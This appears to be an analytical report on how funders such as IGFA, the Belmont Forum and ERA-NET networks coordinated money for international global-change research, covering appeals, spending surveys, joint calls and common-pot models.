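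IGFA began a two-year appeal in October 1996. A year later, some members had still not said what they could contribute, and IGFA set a new deadline of 31 January 1998. By October 1998, IHDP had US$500,000 of its US$1 million target for its three core projects. Its two main sponsors were the German research ministry and the US National Science Foundation. IGFA had just reviewed the programme and found it promising, so IGFA's members had little reason to doubt the quality of the work. IGFA decided to write to them once more, asking for their intentions by 1 December. Further letters in the spring of 2000 again brought few responses.

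Counts of IHDP's supporters vary widely. In 1998, its director said that 48 countries contributed. At a meeting in 2000, Uno Svedin, the Swedish official who chaired IGFA's working group on the subject, said that around ten countries gave steady core support. IHDP's new director, Jill Jäger, told the same meeting that two countries provided most of the money for central operations and four or five others added to it. The 48 may include countries that made very small payments or gave help in kind.

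DIVERSITAS asked IGFA's members to fund its coordinating office with US$346,000 for 2000 and US$395,000 for 2001. IGFA reported promises of US$215,000 for each year, 62 per cent of the first request and 54 per cent of the second. José Sarukhán, who chaired the programme's scientific committee, warned that without more money DIVERSITAS might have to cut back committee meetings, could not start new programmes and might be unable to keep the post of executive director, which it was about to fill.

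IGFA wrote to the agencies that had not contributed. It wanted the letter to include a draft budget showing what DIVERSITAS would do with its existing funds and what it would do with more. By October 2001, contributions from several members had allowed DIVERSITAS to relaunch, but IGFA expected that a lack of money could soon delay the next steps. It asked IHDP and DIVERSITAS for fuller budgets, with a list of priorities and a suggested contribution from each funder. It also asked its chair to approach France about hosting the DIVERSITAS secretariat.

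### Why the appeals brought in so little

Svedin offered IGFA four possible explanations for IHDP's difficulties in 2000, and the discussion left all of them open. One was that agencies might already have been spending as much as they wanted on human dimensions research. But in his written report he described strong growth in the field, mostly outside IHDP, which makes this explanation unlikely, at least for the research itself. The agencies had money for the subject but did not spend it on the programme's core.

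Interest in IHDP might also have lagged behind interest in the research, although IGFA had been trying to raise support for about five years by then. A year later, IHDP still had trouble with countries that decided on small contributions one year at a time.

Svedin's third suggestion was that funders might not find project offices an appealing way to coordinate this kind of research. Yet Canada, the United States and the Netherlands had set up offices for IHDP projects, and Belgium was about to do so. His written report considers almost the opposite possibility, that countries find it easier to pay for an office at home than to support a programme's general services. There is always some national interest in becoming the lead country on a subject, and an agency can often find special money for that.

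The fourth explanation was that closer cooperation between the programmes had increased the demand for money. In 1998, IGFA had discussed how agencies should deal with IGBP, IHDP and several regional networks, which were all asking for the same kind of central funding. An official who receives several such requests may well not answer any of them until it is clear how they fit together.

The best supported of these explanations is that agencies prefer to pay for an office in their own country. It fits the four countries with IHDP offices, the approach to France and the large share of WCRP's income that comes through offices. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because IGBP did collect a general subscription. In 2000 IGBP's director told IGFA that fifty countries supported the programme, including almost every country in IGFA, and that this funding was solid and very stable, though four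 years earlier IGFA had described the funding of IGBP's central work as barely adequate and fragile.

IGBP had a regular system of national contributions, which IHDP and DIVERSITAS lacked in 1998. It also had national committees in more than 74 countries by 1996, while IHDP had 28 in 1998. A committee of local scientists can explain to its own agency why it is being asked to contribute, and an agency that paid last year has a reason to pay again. IGBP was also better established, so these differences do not prove that a similar system would have rescued IHDP. In 1998 IHDP's director thought fees on the United Nations model were unrealistic and preferred voluntary contributions, but by 2001 his successor was proposing a formal scheme like IGBP's.

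WCRP, unlike IHDP and DIVERSITAS, could rely on the WMO to pay for most of its secretariat. In 1998, members of IGFA doubted that this arrangement would work for programmes whose sponsors had small budgets.

They also discussed the European Science Foundation, which required participants in one of its programmes to contribute about US$20,000 a year. Under such a rule, a country cannot benefit without paying, as it can when contributions are only requested by letter. But the rule may also exclude countries that cannot afford the fee, whose data and scientists a global programme needs.

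In 2001 IGFA's chair, Hansvolker Ziegler, arranged the options as a ladder of five steps, which IGFA printed with its report:

1. Some agencies care more than others and take the lead.
2. Funders and well-known scientists bring the separate research communities together.
3. Agencies talk informally with the traditional funders of those communities and simplify matters such as invoices and timetables.
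4. They draw up a list of expected contributions, based on each country's wealth or on how active its researchers are.
5. They negotiate together and consider sending the money through one institution.

The members thought they had already taken the first three steps. They left the other two, which would have set out what each agency should pay, to be discussed over the coming year.

### When an office goes its own way

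Hosted offices brought in money that appeals could not, but they also weakened the programmes' control. Jäger told IGFA in 2000 that some projects had no central office and so could not do the work expected of them, while others had enough money for their offices to operate "virtually independently", without regard to the programme's oversight. She named no offices, and as the director of a programme short of central funds she had an interest in raising the problem. But the problem is plausible, because the host pays the director's salary and the lead agency decides on renewal, while the programme's secretariat may have only advice to offer.

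National interest also determines which projects get staff. In 2021 WCRP was setting up two core projects, one on modelling and observations and one on regional climate information. Stammer and Cleugh hoped each would have an office, but the European Space Agency's money was for the CMIP office, so WCRP had to find other hosts for these two.

The Oslo procedure gives the scientific committee some influence at the start, because it writes the terms of reference and helps choose the host. The procedure does not specify who appoints the director, who approves the yearly work plan or whether the lead agency must consult the committee before renewing the funding. A programme can ask for a say in all three decisions in the terms of reference, and it has the most bargaining power before the office opens. If the office later ignores the programme, the committee can complain to the agency. It can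 also stop recognising the office, but then it has to find another funder for a new one.

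## Comparing what agencies fund with what the programmes need

An international programme may run short of money because agencies spend too little on its subject, which calls for larger budgets, or because they spend plenty on projects on the subject that have no connection with the programme, which calls for better links between existing grants. IGFA compared spending with needs in its resource assessments to find out which problem it faced. It made full assessments for 1992 and 1995 and a reduced one for 1999. According to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 7* (1995), their main purpose was to make coordination easier by giving funders and programmes a basis for discussing both needs and spending.

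### How IGFA made the assessments

The first assessment left doubts about whether members had reported all their funding, and its figures on capital assets were hardly usable. For the second, IGFA collected data on individual projects in a standard format. IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 6* (2001), which covers the 1994 meeting where members planned the survey, defines three categories:

- Core research falls within the scientific agenda of WCRP, IGBP or IHDP, and the programme or one of its core projects has accepted it.
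- Regional or national research is directly related to these programmes.
- Relevant research is everything else that bears on global change.

A project can therefore study exactly what a programme needs and still not be core, because nobody has brought it into the programme. Belgium's federal science office reported in IGFA's *National Updates* (2000) that most of the research it funded was relevant to IGBP and WCRP, but few of the projects were formally linked to either.

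Each country named one contact, who collected project data from its agencies. National committees for the programmes helped sort the projects, and IGBP's project offices checked whether the scientists themselves considered their work part of a core project. Separately, the programmes estimated what their research would need from 1994 to 1998.

In 1996 IGFA tested the sorting on a set of German projects. It reported major discrepancies between what the national side listed as core and what IGBP's projects recognised. Either side could have been wrong, since an agency may list too many projects as core to look internationally active, and an office may not know about work that scientists are doing in its name. IGBP accepted that it needed to be able to identify such work.

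Many of IGBP's core projects thought a useful result was impossible with the time and money available, and some warned that a full survey would disrupt their science. IGFA went ahead, expecting about 2,000 to 2,500 projects worldwide to need checking. Germany funded and coordinated the survey. Funders and programmes compared their figures in Potsdam in August 1997, and the final report appeared shortly before IGFA's meeting in October 1998, almost three years after the end of the year it covered.

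### Enough money, but much of it uncoordinated

Both assessments found that total funding roughly matched what the programmes said they needed. In the first assessment, only about 10 per cent of the money appeared to go to the international programmes. The share for 1995 was about 24 per cent, according to the United States' reply to IGFA in 2000, which would be about US$507 million of the 1995 total of US$2,114 million.

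In the preliminary results for 1995, core research and regional or national research together covered the programmes' requirements, as IGFA noted in 1997, but core research alone fell short for some projects. Total funding could therefore look adequate while programmes remained short. Suppose part of a programme needs US$50 million, and agencies spend US$20 million on core research and US$35 million on regional or national research in the same field. The total exceeds the need by US$5 million, but core funding is US$30 million short. IGFA thought the uncoordinated projects were missing out on common methods, shared databases and the chance to interpret their results in a wider context.

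Spending by programme is harder to establish. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) gave IGFA a breakdown for 1999 that listed US$30.8 million for WCRP-related research and US$25.2 million for IGBP-related research. Together these were two-thirds of NERC's spending on global change, excluding biodiversity. That share is far above 24 per cent, but "related" research is a much looser category than core research.

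The finding that funding was adequate depends on the estimates of need, which came from the programmes' own offices. An office that hopes for more money has a reason to overstate its needs. But IGFA wanted scientists to know how much money was likely to be available so that they would plan realistically. In 1995 it told IHDP's predecessor that its work plan was too ambitious for its likely resources. If programmes cut their plans to fit the expected budgets, their stated needs will match the funding regardless of how much the science requires.

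A programme can also have gaps even when its total funding matches its total need. For example, agencies could spend the full cost of a global ocean survey but send every ship to the North Atlantic, leaving the other oceans unsurveyed.

### Why the 1999 version settled so little

In 1998 IGFA planned another full assessment, of spending in 2000. It expected coordination to cost US$300,000. That figure excluded the work within each country, which several members had found excessive the last time. A year later the members chose a "light" assessment instead, in which each country would report its own total for 1999. IGFA's *National Updates 2002* (2002) confirms that the members had abandoned extensive data collection and wanted a light version every other year. It also warns that definitions of global change research may differ between countries.

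The table shows some of the replies for 1999.

| Country | Reported spending, US$ million | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,682 | Includes overheads and US$937 million for observation from space |
| Germany | 268 | Two main agencies; includes only some overheads |
| United Kingdom | 178 | Funding agencies, with overheads and biodiversity |
| France | 81 | Includes US$50 million from the space agency; leaves out permanent staff, who would bring it to about 130 |
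| Norway | 11 | Research Council only |
| Canada | 10 | One agency, direct costs only |
| Netherlands | 7 | Funding agencies; leaves out overheads and ship time |

The four largest figures add up to US$2,209 million, slightly more than the 1995 total for all of IGFA's members. Without the American satellites and the French space agency, they add up to US$1,222 million. Judging whether spending rose or fell after 1995 therefore depends largely on treating satellites the same way in both years.

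Exchange rates caused a similar problem. German spending rose by 4 per cent in marks between 1995 and 1999 but fell by 21 per cent in dollars. Some national totals were little more than guesses. Norway assumed that its Research Council paid for 40 per cent of the country's research on global change, used that to calculate a national total of US$28 million, and then reported the same 40 per cent as the Council's share.

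IGFA based its view that spending had held up since 1995 partly on the increases that most countries reported at the meeting. The written replies are less encouraging, since nine of the nineteen, including those from the UK, France and Canada, describe funding as stable or nearly so.

The light version also dropped the project lists, so it could not show whether more of the money was going to core research. The United States, by far the largest funder, estimated its contribution to the international programmes by applying its 24 per cent share from 1995 to its 1999 research budget, excluding satellites, so the estimate could not show whether that share had changed.

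### Moving projects into the core

IGFA's remedy was to bring more existing projects into the programmes. It thought some regional or national projects had strong potential to become core, and its members heard in 1998 that research had already shifted considerably from relevant to core.

Some of that shift was probably real. IGBP began its research only in 1990, so many of its projects were still new during the first survey. But the share going to the programmes more than doubled in three years, and in that time IGFA also changed how it collected and checked the data. Some of the increase may come from better records or more generous labelling of projects.

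In the invented case above, agencies could close the gap by moving US$30 million of regional or national research into the core. But if no project changed its methods or shared more data, scientists could compare only as many measurements as before.

The move adds scientific value when it leads a project to change its work. A team measuring how much carbon a forest absorbs might adopt the programme's protocol, add an instrument that other sites use and send its data to a common archive. Its results would then help test models of forests in general. The benefit is smaller if the team already does all this, although listing the project still helps others find the data.

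Other projects have nothing to gain. A study of how one town manages its water supply may answer the town's question well without an international protocol, and following one could take time away from the people the study is meant to help. IGFA recognised that there would always be research of this kind, and that there should be. A funder group therefore should not aim to make every project core.

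### Giving credit for fit

At IGFA's 1996 meeting, IGBP's executive director, Chris Rapley, proposed that agencies favour projects belonging to the international programmes. A "relevance-check" could precede normal peer review. Some members found the idea interesting, and IGFA passed it to its steering group.

The proposal would have used existing budgets to strengthen coordination, but it had risks. The scientists who write a programme's plan may also apply for the grants, so giving credit for fitting it can favour insiders. It can also count against a good idea that the plan did not foresee. Applicants who know that fit earns points also have a reason to mention IGBP whether or not they intend to work with it.

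How much this matters depends on how much weight an agency gives to fit. If fit only decides between proposals that reviewers have rated equally, it affects a few grants near the cut-off. If the agency checks fit first and excludes proposals that fail, peer reviewers never see some of the best work. An agency can limit relabelling by giving credit only for specific commitments, such as a date for releasing data, and checking that they have been met before it makes the last payment.

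In 1997 IGFA suggested that agencies "might" treat fit with core research as an additional criterion or advantage, but it left this out of the recommendations it adopted. Those recommendations were about money for coordination and closer work with the programmes on future assessments.

No agency seems to have changed its grant criteria as Rapley proposed. IGFA (1997) noted that links between national research and the programmes were becoming more explicit, but the 2000 replies show no sign of a relevance check. Canada's research council for science and engineering compared applications on merit within each discipline. Germany's DFG accepted individual proposals on any subject, while the research ministry required projects to fit its own national programmes. The European Commission gave policy relevance a major part in its evaluation.

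The closest cases were in smaller countries. The Austrian Academy of Sciences had about US$146,000 a year for projects within the framework of IGBP and WCRP. Belgium had modelled its national programme on the international research agenda, so reviewers did not have to score how well each proposal fitted that agenda. Yet few Belgian projects had formal links to IGBP or WCRP, according to the Belgian reply. This evidence is not conclusive. IGFA had asked about spending and coordination money, so an agency could have changed its criteria without mentioning it.

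IGFA was more successful at exchanging information. Each year, members reported on their budgets, policies and new programmes, and could use the meeting to invite others to help fund particular activities. In 2000, for example, Norway announced a project on North Atlantic circulation and expected to work closely with similar British research. NERC's report described a new £4.85 million programme on how the Atlantic and the atmosphere together affect Europe's climate. An official who read both reports could put the two groups in touch early.

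National reports can also help a programme improve its plans. The Research Council of Norway asked more than ten research organisations to comment on the science plans of two IHDP projects and passed the comments to the projects' committees. But responding to the reports remained voluntary. In 1996 IGFA had stated that it must not become a "super-funding" agency or a lobbying group.

### What the reviews of WCRP found

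In the late 2000s IGFA joined WCRP's three sponsors in commissioning a review of the programme. The panel included scientists who knew WCRP and representatives of the sponsors and IGFA. It met three times in 2008, and one meeting overlapped for a day with a meeting of a panel reviewing IGBP. According to ICSU's 2009 review, the main question was what scientists, sponsors and users gained from WCRP that they would not have had without it.

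The panel did not examine the core projects in depth. It relied on documents, interviews, a questionnaire with 23 responses, and an earlier consultancy report based on interviews with 85 people. These methods can show whether people find a programme useful, but not how much agencies spend on its priorities, which IGFA's surveys had tried to measure.

The panel praised WCRP's science but concluded that the programme lacked the "focus, planning, and funding" to meet the challenges ahead. The strategy WCRP adopted in 2005 set no future priorities and had no plan for carrying it out. Respondents thought the programme had less impact within individual countries than internationally and regionally, which is a serious weakness because it depends on national agencies.

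The finding on money does not necessarily contradict IGFA's conclusion that funding was adequate. The panel was concerned with the programme's own resources as well as with research, and demand had grown since 1995 because governments now wanted regional predictions to help them adapt to climate change. The panel thought WCRP's activities had grown to require more research, infrastructure and coordination than society was willing to pay for.

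The panel advised WCRP to set clear priorities together with the other programmes, look for money beyond its traditional sources and work through IGFA. It also wanted the sponsors to meet regularly and organise a twelve-month study of how the programmes could work together. The advice on money was difficult to follow because, as the consultants had already found, WCRP had little experience of raising funds outside the usual science agencies and no resources for doing so. The sponsors were not obliged to accept any of the recommendations.

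Later evidence suggests that the two main problems persisted. WCRP's planning staff had eight members at the time of the review and an annual budget of about US$3 million from 2004 to 2007. By 2021 the Geneva secretariat had four posts. The income that Stammer and Cleugh recorded for 2015 to 2020 averaged about CHF 2 million a year, though it may not cover the same items as the earlier budget. Five years after the review, IGFA, through which WCRP was supposed to find new support, decided to merge with the Belmont Forum.

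The unclear division of resources that Slingo and colleagues criticised in 2018 makes it hard for a funder to judge whether a request for more money reflects a real gap or a reluctance to stop something else. Their advice about specific products also applies to gaps, because an agency can respond more easily to a request for a missing set of ocean measurements than to a complaint about a general shortage of ocean research.

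### Making such a survey now

A funder group should first agree on what to count. For each grant, it should record the subject, the amount in the original currency, the dates, and whether the amount includes salaries and overheads. It should list satellites, computers and other large facilities separately. The group can then convert all amounts at one fixed exchange rate, so that a fall in the mark does not look like a cut in research funding.

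The form should ask whether each project uses a shared method, whether and when it will release its data, and whether an international programme has accepted it. The survey team can then use the answers to assign each project to a category. A funder could still exaggerate, but it would have to make a specific claim that others can check.

Confidential grants need separate treatment. IGFA planned an online database of individual projects for members and programme offices, which would not suit a private foundation that keeps some grants secret. Such a funder could give the details to a small secretariat that publishes only totals. Each total should combine at least three funders, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own spending to find the other's. A funder that will not share details even with the secretariat can report one sum for each broad subject. The survey should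 state how much of the funding has not been checked by anyone, since a gap of US$10 million means little if US$30 million of grants are hidden.

A full survey every three years would record most three-year grants once. Between surveys, members could send a short notice each year of the calls they are planning. These notices would probably be more useful than the survey, because an agency can change a call it has not yet published much more easily than a grant it has already awarded.

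Programme offices know their needs best, but they should not be the only judges of the funding gaps. They could submit their estimates before they see the funding totals, with separate budgets for a modest and an ambitious plan. In 1996, IGFA's working group on human dimensions suggested that IHDP do something similar. A panel of scientists who do not expect to receive the money can then compare needs with grants and publish the reasons for its conclusions.

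The panel does not have to check every project. If there are about 2,500, as in IGFA's survey, and roughly a quarter are core, a random sample of 200 will normally give the core share to within six percentage points. This measures the share of projects rather than money, so the panel should also check all the largest grants. Where a funder and a programme office disagree about a project, the survey can record both answers, because many disagreements may mean that the categories need changing.

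## Running a joint call when each funder pays its own researchers

Through IGFA, an agency could learn that a subject was short of money, but it could do little except point out the gap or run its own competition. Since 2012, the Belmont Forum has run joint calls that let several agencies act on such a gap together, with each normally paying only its own researchers.

### Why agency heads founded the Forum

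The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NERC hosted the Belmont Forum's founding conference in 2009 at the Belmont Conference Center in Maryland. Tim Killeen of the NSF and Alan Thorpe of NERC led the effort. They were concerned that national programmes on floods, droughts and other hazards were wasting money and opportunities because nobody coordinated them. The forum was for people senior enough to commit their agencies' money, and it gave seats to Brazil, China, India and South Africa alongside richer countries.

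The founders set out what they wanted from research in a short statement, the Belmont Challenge. In the version in force in 2013 (reprinted by the Belmont Forum in 2015), its goal was knowledge to help people act on environmental change in their own regions and adapt to it. This would require predictions for particular regions and for decades ahead, better observing systems, a larger role for the social sciences, and attention to several pressures acting at once. The priorities were coasts, water, food and ecosystems, carbon, and the most vulnerable societies.

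Prediction and observation are WCRP's own subjects, but the founders wanted them to inform decisions. Later versions of the Challenge moved further from physical climate science. Since 2016 it has called for "transdisciplinary" research, which scientists from different fields plan and carry out with people outside universities, such as farmers or city officials. Regional and decadal prediction is now part of one of eight supporting goals, listed in *Evaluation of the Belmont Forum* (2020), an external evaluation by Vermeer, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues that the Forum commissioned.

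### The merger with IGFA

Most of IGFA's members had no seat on the Forum. IGFA elected two agencies to represent them, and the other seats belonged to the larger funders, the newly industrialised countries and two international science councils. After the first joint calls attracted attention, more agencies wanted to join the Forum directly. The Forum had already opened its calls to the rest of IGFA, so there was little reason to keep the two memberships separate.

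In Beijing in October 2014, all of IGFA's members supported the merger. The proposal required members of the new Forum to support joint calls and contribute towards a secretariat. The minutes (IGFA, 2014) record a worry that the proposal concentrated on joint calls, and the view that the Forum should also continue IGFA's older work of aligning research strategies and exchanging information.

The worry seems to have been justified. The Forum's 2015 terms of reference still mention common strategies and the alignment of research, but they require a member to have taken part in a joint call, not to compare its plans or spending with anyone else's. The listed tasks of the new Forum's annual meeting do not include the national reports that IGFA's members gave each other every year. By 2020, Vermeer and colleagues described the Forum as fully focused on organising calls and using their results.

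The merger also weakened the position of scientists' own organisations. The heads of ICSU and its counterpart for the social sciences had been full members of the Forum. In Beijing the funders decided that only funding agencies could be members, and the two councils became associates. Organisations that do not fund research can now attend the plenary as partners, but they cannot vote.

The Forum's highest authority is its plenary, which meets at least once a year. It needs a quorum of two-thirds of members and decides by simple majority if it cannot reach consensus. A majority can approve a theme but cannot make any member pay for it. Between meetings, an elected steering committee advises two co-chairs, one of whom should come from outside the G7 group of rich countries. A small secretariat does the daily work. In July 2020 the Forum had 30 members and six partners.

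### From a theme to separate grants

Only a member can propose a theme or lead a call, according to the Belmont Forum's *Join Us*. In Beijing the chair presented eight ideas and asked who was interested. Four agencies expressed interest in a proposal on the future of cities. The São Paulo Research Foundation (FAPESP) thought a proposal on the "critical zone", the layer of the planet between the bedrock and the treetops, was too similar to one on food and water. It preferred the food and water proposal because that one included the humanities. Asking early takes little effort and shows which themes interest funders.

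The next stage, scoping, turns a theme into the text of a call. Members decide at the plenary whether to take part, and hold workshops with researchers and others who know the subject. Scientists who might later apply can attend, but they may not draft any part of the call. This rule limits insiders' advantage but cannot remove it, because scientists at the workshop can still argue for a topic and have more time than others to prepare a proposal.

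At least three Belmont Forum members must take part in each call. An implementation plan lists what each funder will contribute and the restrictions it will apply. These pledges are not binding, because the Forum's 2012 memorandum, which still governs the calls, creates no legal obligations and makes every contribution subject to the availability of funds. Contributions can be staff time or other in-kind help and need not be new money. SSHRC, Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities, signed the memorandum in March 2012 without offering any additional or dedicated funds.

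One of the funders then sets up a programme office, at its own expense, to publish the call and organise the review. The group of programme coordinators, made up of one authorised representative from each funder, makes the joint decisions. A funder can join this group for a single call without becoming a member of the Forum. At least thirteen new funders did so in 2024. Each funder also names a contact who can explain its national rules to applicants.

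The call has a common text and an annex from each funder. In 2012, teams had to include research groups from at least three countries with a funder in the call. The current rule is stricter. The Belmont Forum's *Vulnerability and resilience management for socio-environmental systems in exposed territories* (2025), a call known as Resilience, required teams to include organisations from at least three countries, not counting any that paid their own way, and to request support from at least three of the participating funders. A team from two countries therefore could not qualify by adding a self-funded partner in a third. Teams also had to combine natural and social science and involve partners outside research, such as a company or a local authority.

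Applicants must satisfy every funder they ask for money, and the funders do not all pay for the same things. In the Belmont Forum's 2025 Resilience call, the Japan Science and Technology Agency invited proposals for networking between researchers (JST's *2025 Belmont Forum Collaborative Research Action (CRA) Resilience* (2025)). A Japanese group that needed money for a large field study would have had to find it elsewhere or leave the fieldwork to its partners.

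Under the memorandum, each full proposal should have three outside reviewers and must have at least two. A panel of experts then ranks the proposals, and no reviewer may sit on it. Each funder nominates two panel members, and the chair and vice-chair should ideally come from countries without a funder in the call. If the eleven funders of the 2012 call on coastal vulnerability followed these rules, they had a panel of 24 people to rank nine full applications. That takes a lot of experts' time, but it gives every funder some assurance that its own experts helped to set the ranking. Since 2024 the Forum has banned AI tools in reviews to protect confidentiality.

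The coordinators' group uses the ranking to choose which projects to recommend, and each funder then formally decides whether to fund its own part. If one funder cannot confirm its part after two months, the others may reconsider the proposal and look for a solution. If two or more cannot confirm, the project gets nothing. This is a real risk for applicants, since a project with five funders needs five separate approvals after winning the competition.

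A successful team receives several grants. The Belmont Forum's *About* gives the example of a team from the United States, South Africa and Japan, in which each participant gets money from institutions in their own country. Each grant follows its funder's rules on matters such as research ethics and intellectual property, so before the money arrives, the partners have to agree on who will own the results.

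The original rules also required each group to report only to its own funder. The Resilience call adds a joint report, which the team leader must submit by 15 June each year. Without it, nobody would be responsible for checking whether the separately funded parts had formed one project. Teams must also budget for at least three members to attend meetings at the start, middle and end of the project.

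### When one funder runs out of money

Suppose four funders hold a joint call. Funder A pledges €1.5 million, B €0.6 million, and C and D €1 million each. The panel recommends four projects. The table shows how much each project needs from each funder, in millions of euros.

| Project, in order of rank | A | B | C | D | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 1.0 | Funded |
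| P2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 1.0 | Funded |
| P3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | Not funded |
| P4 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Funded |
| Pledged | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 | |
| Unspent | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | |

The first two projects use all of B's money. P3 fails because B cannot pay its €200,000 share, although A and C could pay theirs. P4, which the panel ranked lower, goes ahead because it has no partner in B's country. The funders spend €2.9 million and leave €1.2 million unspent, six times the amount P3 lacked.

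The 2012 memorandum anticipates such gaps and lists four kinds of flexibility:

- A funder need not spend all the money it has reserved if there are too few good proposals.
- A funder may find extra money.
- A funder may pay a foreign team directly.
- A funder may pay a foreign team through a subcontract.

Letting funders keep unspent money stops A, C and D from feeling they must spend it on weak projects, but it does not help P3. Any of the other three options would let P3 go ahead: B could find another €200,000, D could pay B's researchers directly, or A could let its own researchers hire B's as subcontractors. In each case, €200,000 would make an €800,000 project possible.

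These solutions depend on what each funder's rules allow. The NSF and two Swedish agencies, Sida and Formas, jointly funded a project that rebuilt coral reefs in Madagascar, according to the Belmont Forum's *Annual Report 2024*. Sida can pay researchers anywhere, which presumably helped to fund the university in Madagascar that co-led the project. Where no funder can pay abroad, researchers from a country without a participating agency can join only at their own expense. This is probably one reason only about 7.4 per cent of the people working on the Forum's projects are from low- and middle-income countries.

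### What a common pot would change

If the four funders put their money into a common pot, they could pay for all four projects, which cost €3.7 million together, and have €0.4 million left. The panel's ranking alone would determine which projects were funded, and a researcher's chances would not depend on how many good applicants came from the same country.

The drawback of a common pot is that money crosses borders. If each funder pays in proportion to its pledge, D pays about €900,000, but its researchers receive €600,000. B pays about €540,000, and its researchers receive €800,000. About €300,000 of D's research budget would go abroad. National agencies struggle to allow this, so the Forum's founders ruled out requiring a common pot from the start.

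A common pot also gives each funder less reason to pledge more. When each funder pays its own researchers, B's researchers lose their place in P3 if B pledges only a little, and they are likely to complain. In a common pot they keep their place because of the project's ranking, so B can pledge little and leave the others to pay. Coordinated funding wastes more money in a given call, but it encourages each agency to pledge enough.

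It also affects how researchers choose their partners. A team that expects B to run out of money has a reason to leave out B's researchers, even if they are the best in the field. P4 succeeded because it included none of B's researchers, whether or not its members planned this.

### Mixed models in Europe

European agencies have tried several arrangements between these two. In an ERA-NET Cofund, national agencies hold a joint call and the European Commission adds up to 33 per cent of the cost. The agencies decide how to use the Commission's money. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls*, guidance from a support service for such networks, describes three ways:

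- In a virtual common pot, the Commission's money increases every national budget by the same proportion.
- In a real common pot, it fills gaps in the list of projects, whichever country they occur in.
- In a mixed model, part of it increases the national budgets and the rest forms a "balancing pot" for gaps.

An outside donor could do the same for the invented call. Suppose it adds €410,000, or 10 per cent of the pledges. As a virtual common pot, this raises B's budget from €600,000 to €660,000. B needs €800,000 for its part of three projects, so P3 still fails. As a real common pot, the money covers B's missing €200,000, with more than half left over. If the funders divide the gift equally between the two uses, B's budget rises to €630,000 and a balancing pot of €205,000 covers the remaining €170,000. With these figures, the balancing pot needs at least 40 per cent of the gift to save P3.

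Real networks chose similar proportions. ERA-LEARN's *First experiences of ERA-NET Cofund Projects* (2015) reports a survey of nine networks. Two-thirds used a mixed model, with 30 to 50 per cent of the Commission's money in the balancing pot. The other third planned to put all of it into a real common pot, so some of their agencies might receive none of the Commission's money. A year later, the split between the two models was about 70 to 30.

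Gaps matter even more in these calls than in the Forum's, because the Commission requires the networks to follow the ranking strictly. The list ends at the first gap, at least for calculating the Commission's contribution. Under that rule, the invented call would stop after P2, with €2 million spent and €2.1 million left. This is fairer to P3, since no lower-ranked project overtakes it, but it leaves more money unspent.

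Joint calls can leave large amounts unspent. In a 2013 call by M-ERA.NET, a network for materials research, the agencies spent only 61 per cent of the national money they had committed, according to ERA-LEARN's *ERA-NET COFUND EC Top-up distribution* (2016). *Analysis of ERA-NET Cofund actions under Horizon 2020* (2016), by Gøtke, Amanatidou and colleagues, found that about 18 per cent of the Commission's contribution went unspent on average under an earlier version of the scheme. Coordinators mostly blamed this on countries whose researchers won too few places to use their national budgets.

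WaterWorks 2014, a mixed-model call on water, used 94 per cent of its committed budget. National money made up 67 per cent of the funding, the virtual pot 22 per cent and the real pot 11 per cent. The agencies had agreed that second-stage requests should not exceed three times any country's budget. At least three countries then raised their budgets because their researchers were doing well, and some partners left their share of the Commission's money in the real pot.

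E-Rare-3, a network for research on rare diseases, used figures from its earlier calls to predict which agencies would run short of money. It asked those agencies to raise their budgets or limit how much each team could receive, and encouraged applicants to include researchers from countries that usually left money unspent. The network funded 19 of the 21 projects its reviewers recommended.

These results show that agencies can fill most gaps, but not how much the balancing pot contributed. Its effect is probably smaller than the difference between 61 and 94 per cent, because the calls covered different subjects and Gøtke and colleagues presented WaterWorks and E-Rare-3 as examples of good practice. Planning and extra national money also helped. Some networks also filled gaps by giving several projects the same score, which let the agencies choose a combination they could afford but made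 the ranking less exact.

A balancing pot needs rules to stop agencies from relying on it. In ERA-HDHL, a network for research on diet and health, no agency could receive more from the pot than it had itself spent on the projects, or more than a quarter of the money set aside for gaps. Under its rules, no agency would ever have to put national money into the real common pot either. Agreeing on such rules takes time. In the survey by Gøtke and colleagues, 28 per cent of the coordinators thought the burden of taking part outweighed the benefits, compared with about 18 per cent of the other partners.

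The Commission's money made these models possible, and the Forum has no comparable source. Its 2016 call on urban food, water and energy supplies was an exception because it was also an ERA-NET Cofund. That call had a total budget of €28.5 million, according to ERA-LEARN. In other calls, a willing member or a foundation could provide a small balancing pot. In the invented case, €200,000, or 5 per cent of the pledges, would be enough. The fundraising arm that the Forum founded in 2025 could in principle collect such money, though the Forum describes its purpose more broadly as supporting researchers, training and projects.

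### What the calls have funded

The table's figures on applications and awards come from Vermeer and colleagues, and the committed sums come from the Forum's annual report for 2024. Amounts are in millions of euros. A dash means there is no figure for registrations, the first step in applying.

| Call | Registrations | Full applications | Awards | Awarded | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal vulnerability, 2012 | 61 | 9 | 7 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
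| Freshwater security, 2012 | 76 | 9 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Food security and land use, 2013 | 24 | 17 | 7 | 5.7 | 20.1 |
| Arctic, 2014 | – | 46 | 10 | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Biodiversity, 2014 | – | 9 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Climate predictability, 2015 | 39 | 16 | 8 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| Mountains, 2015 | 83 | 27 | 6 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Cities, food, water and energy, 2016 | 76 | 39 | 16 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| Transformations to sustainability, 2016 | 274 | 39 | 12 | 11.7 | 19.9 |
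| Biodiversity, 2017 | 143 | 135 | 22 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Oceans, 2018 | 58 | 22 | 13 | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| Data infrastructure, 2018 | – | 9 | 3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Arctic, 2019 | – | 24 | 8 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Climate, environment and health, 2019 | 78 | 59 | 9 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| Disaster risk, 2019 | – | 34 | 5 | 5.4 | 12.1 |

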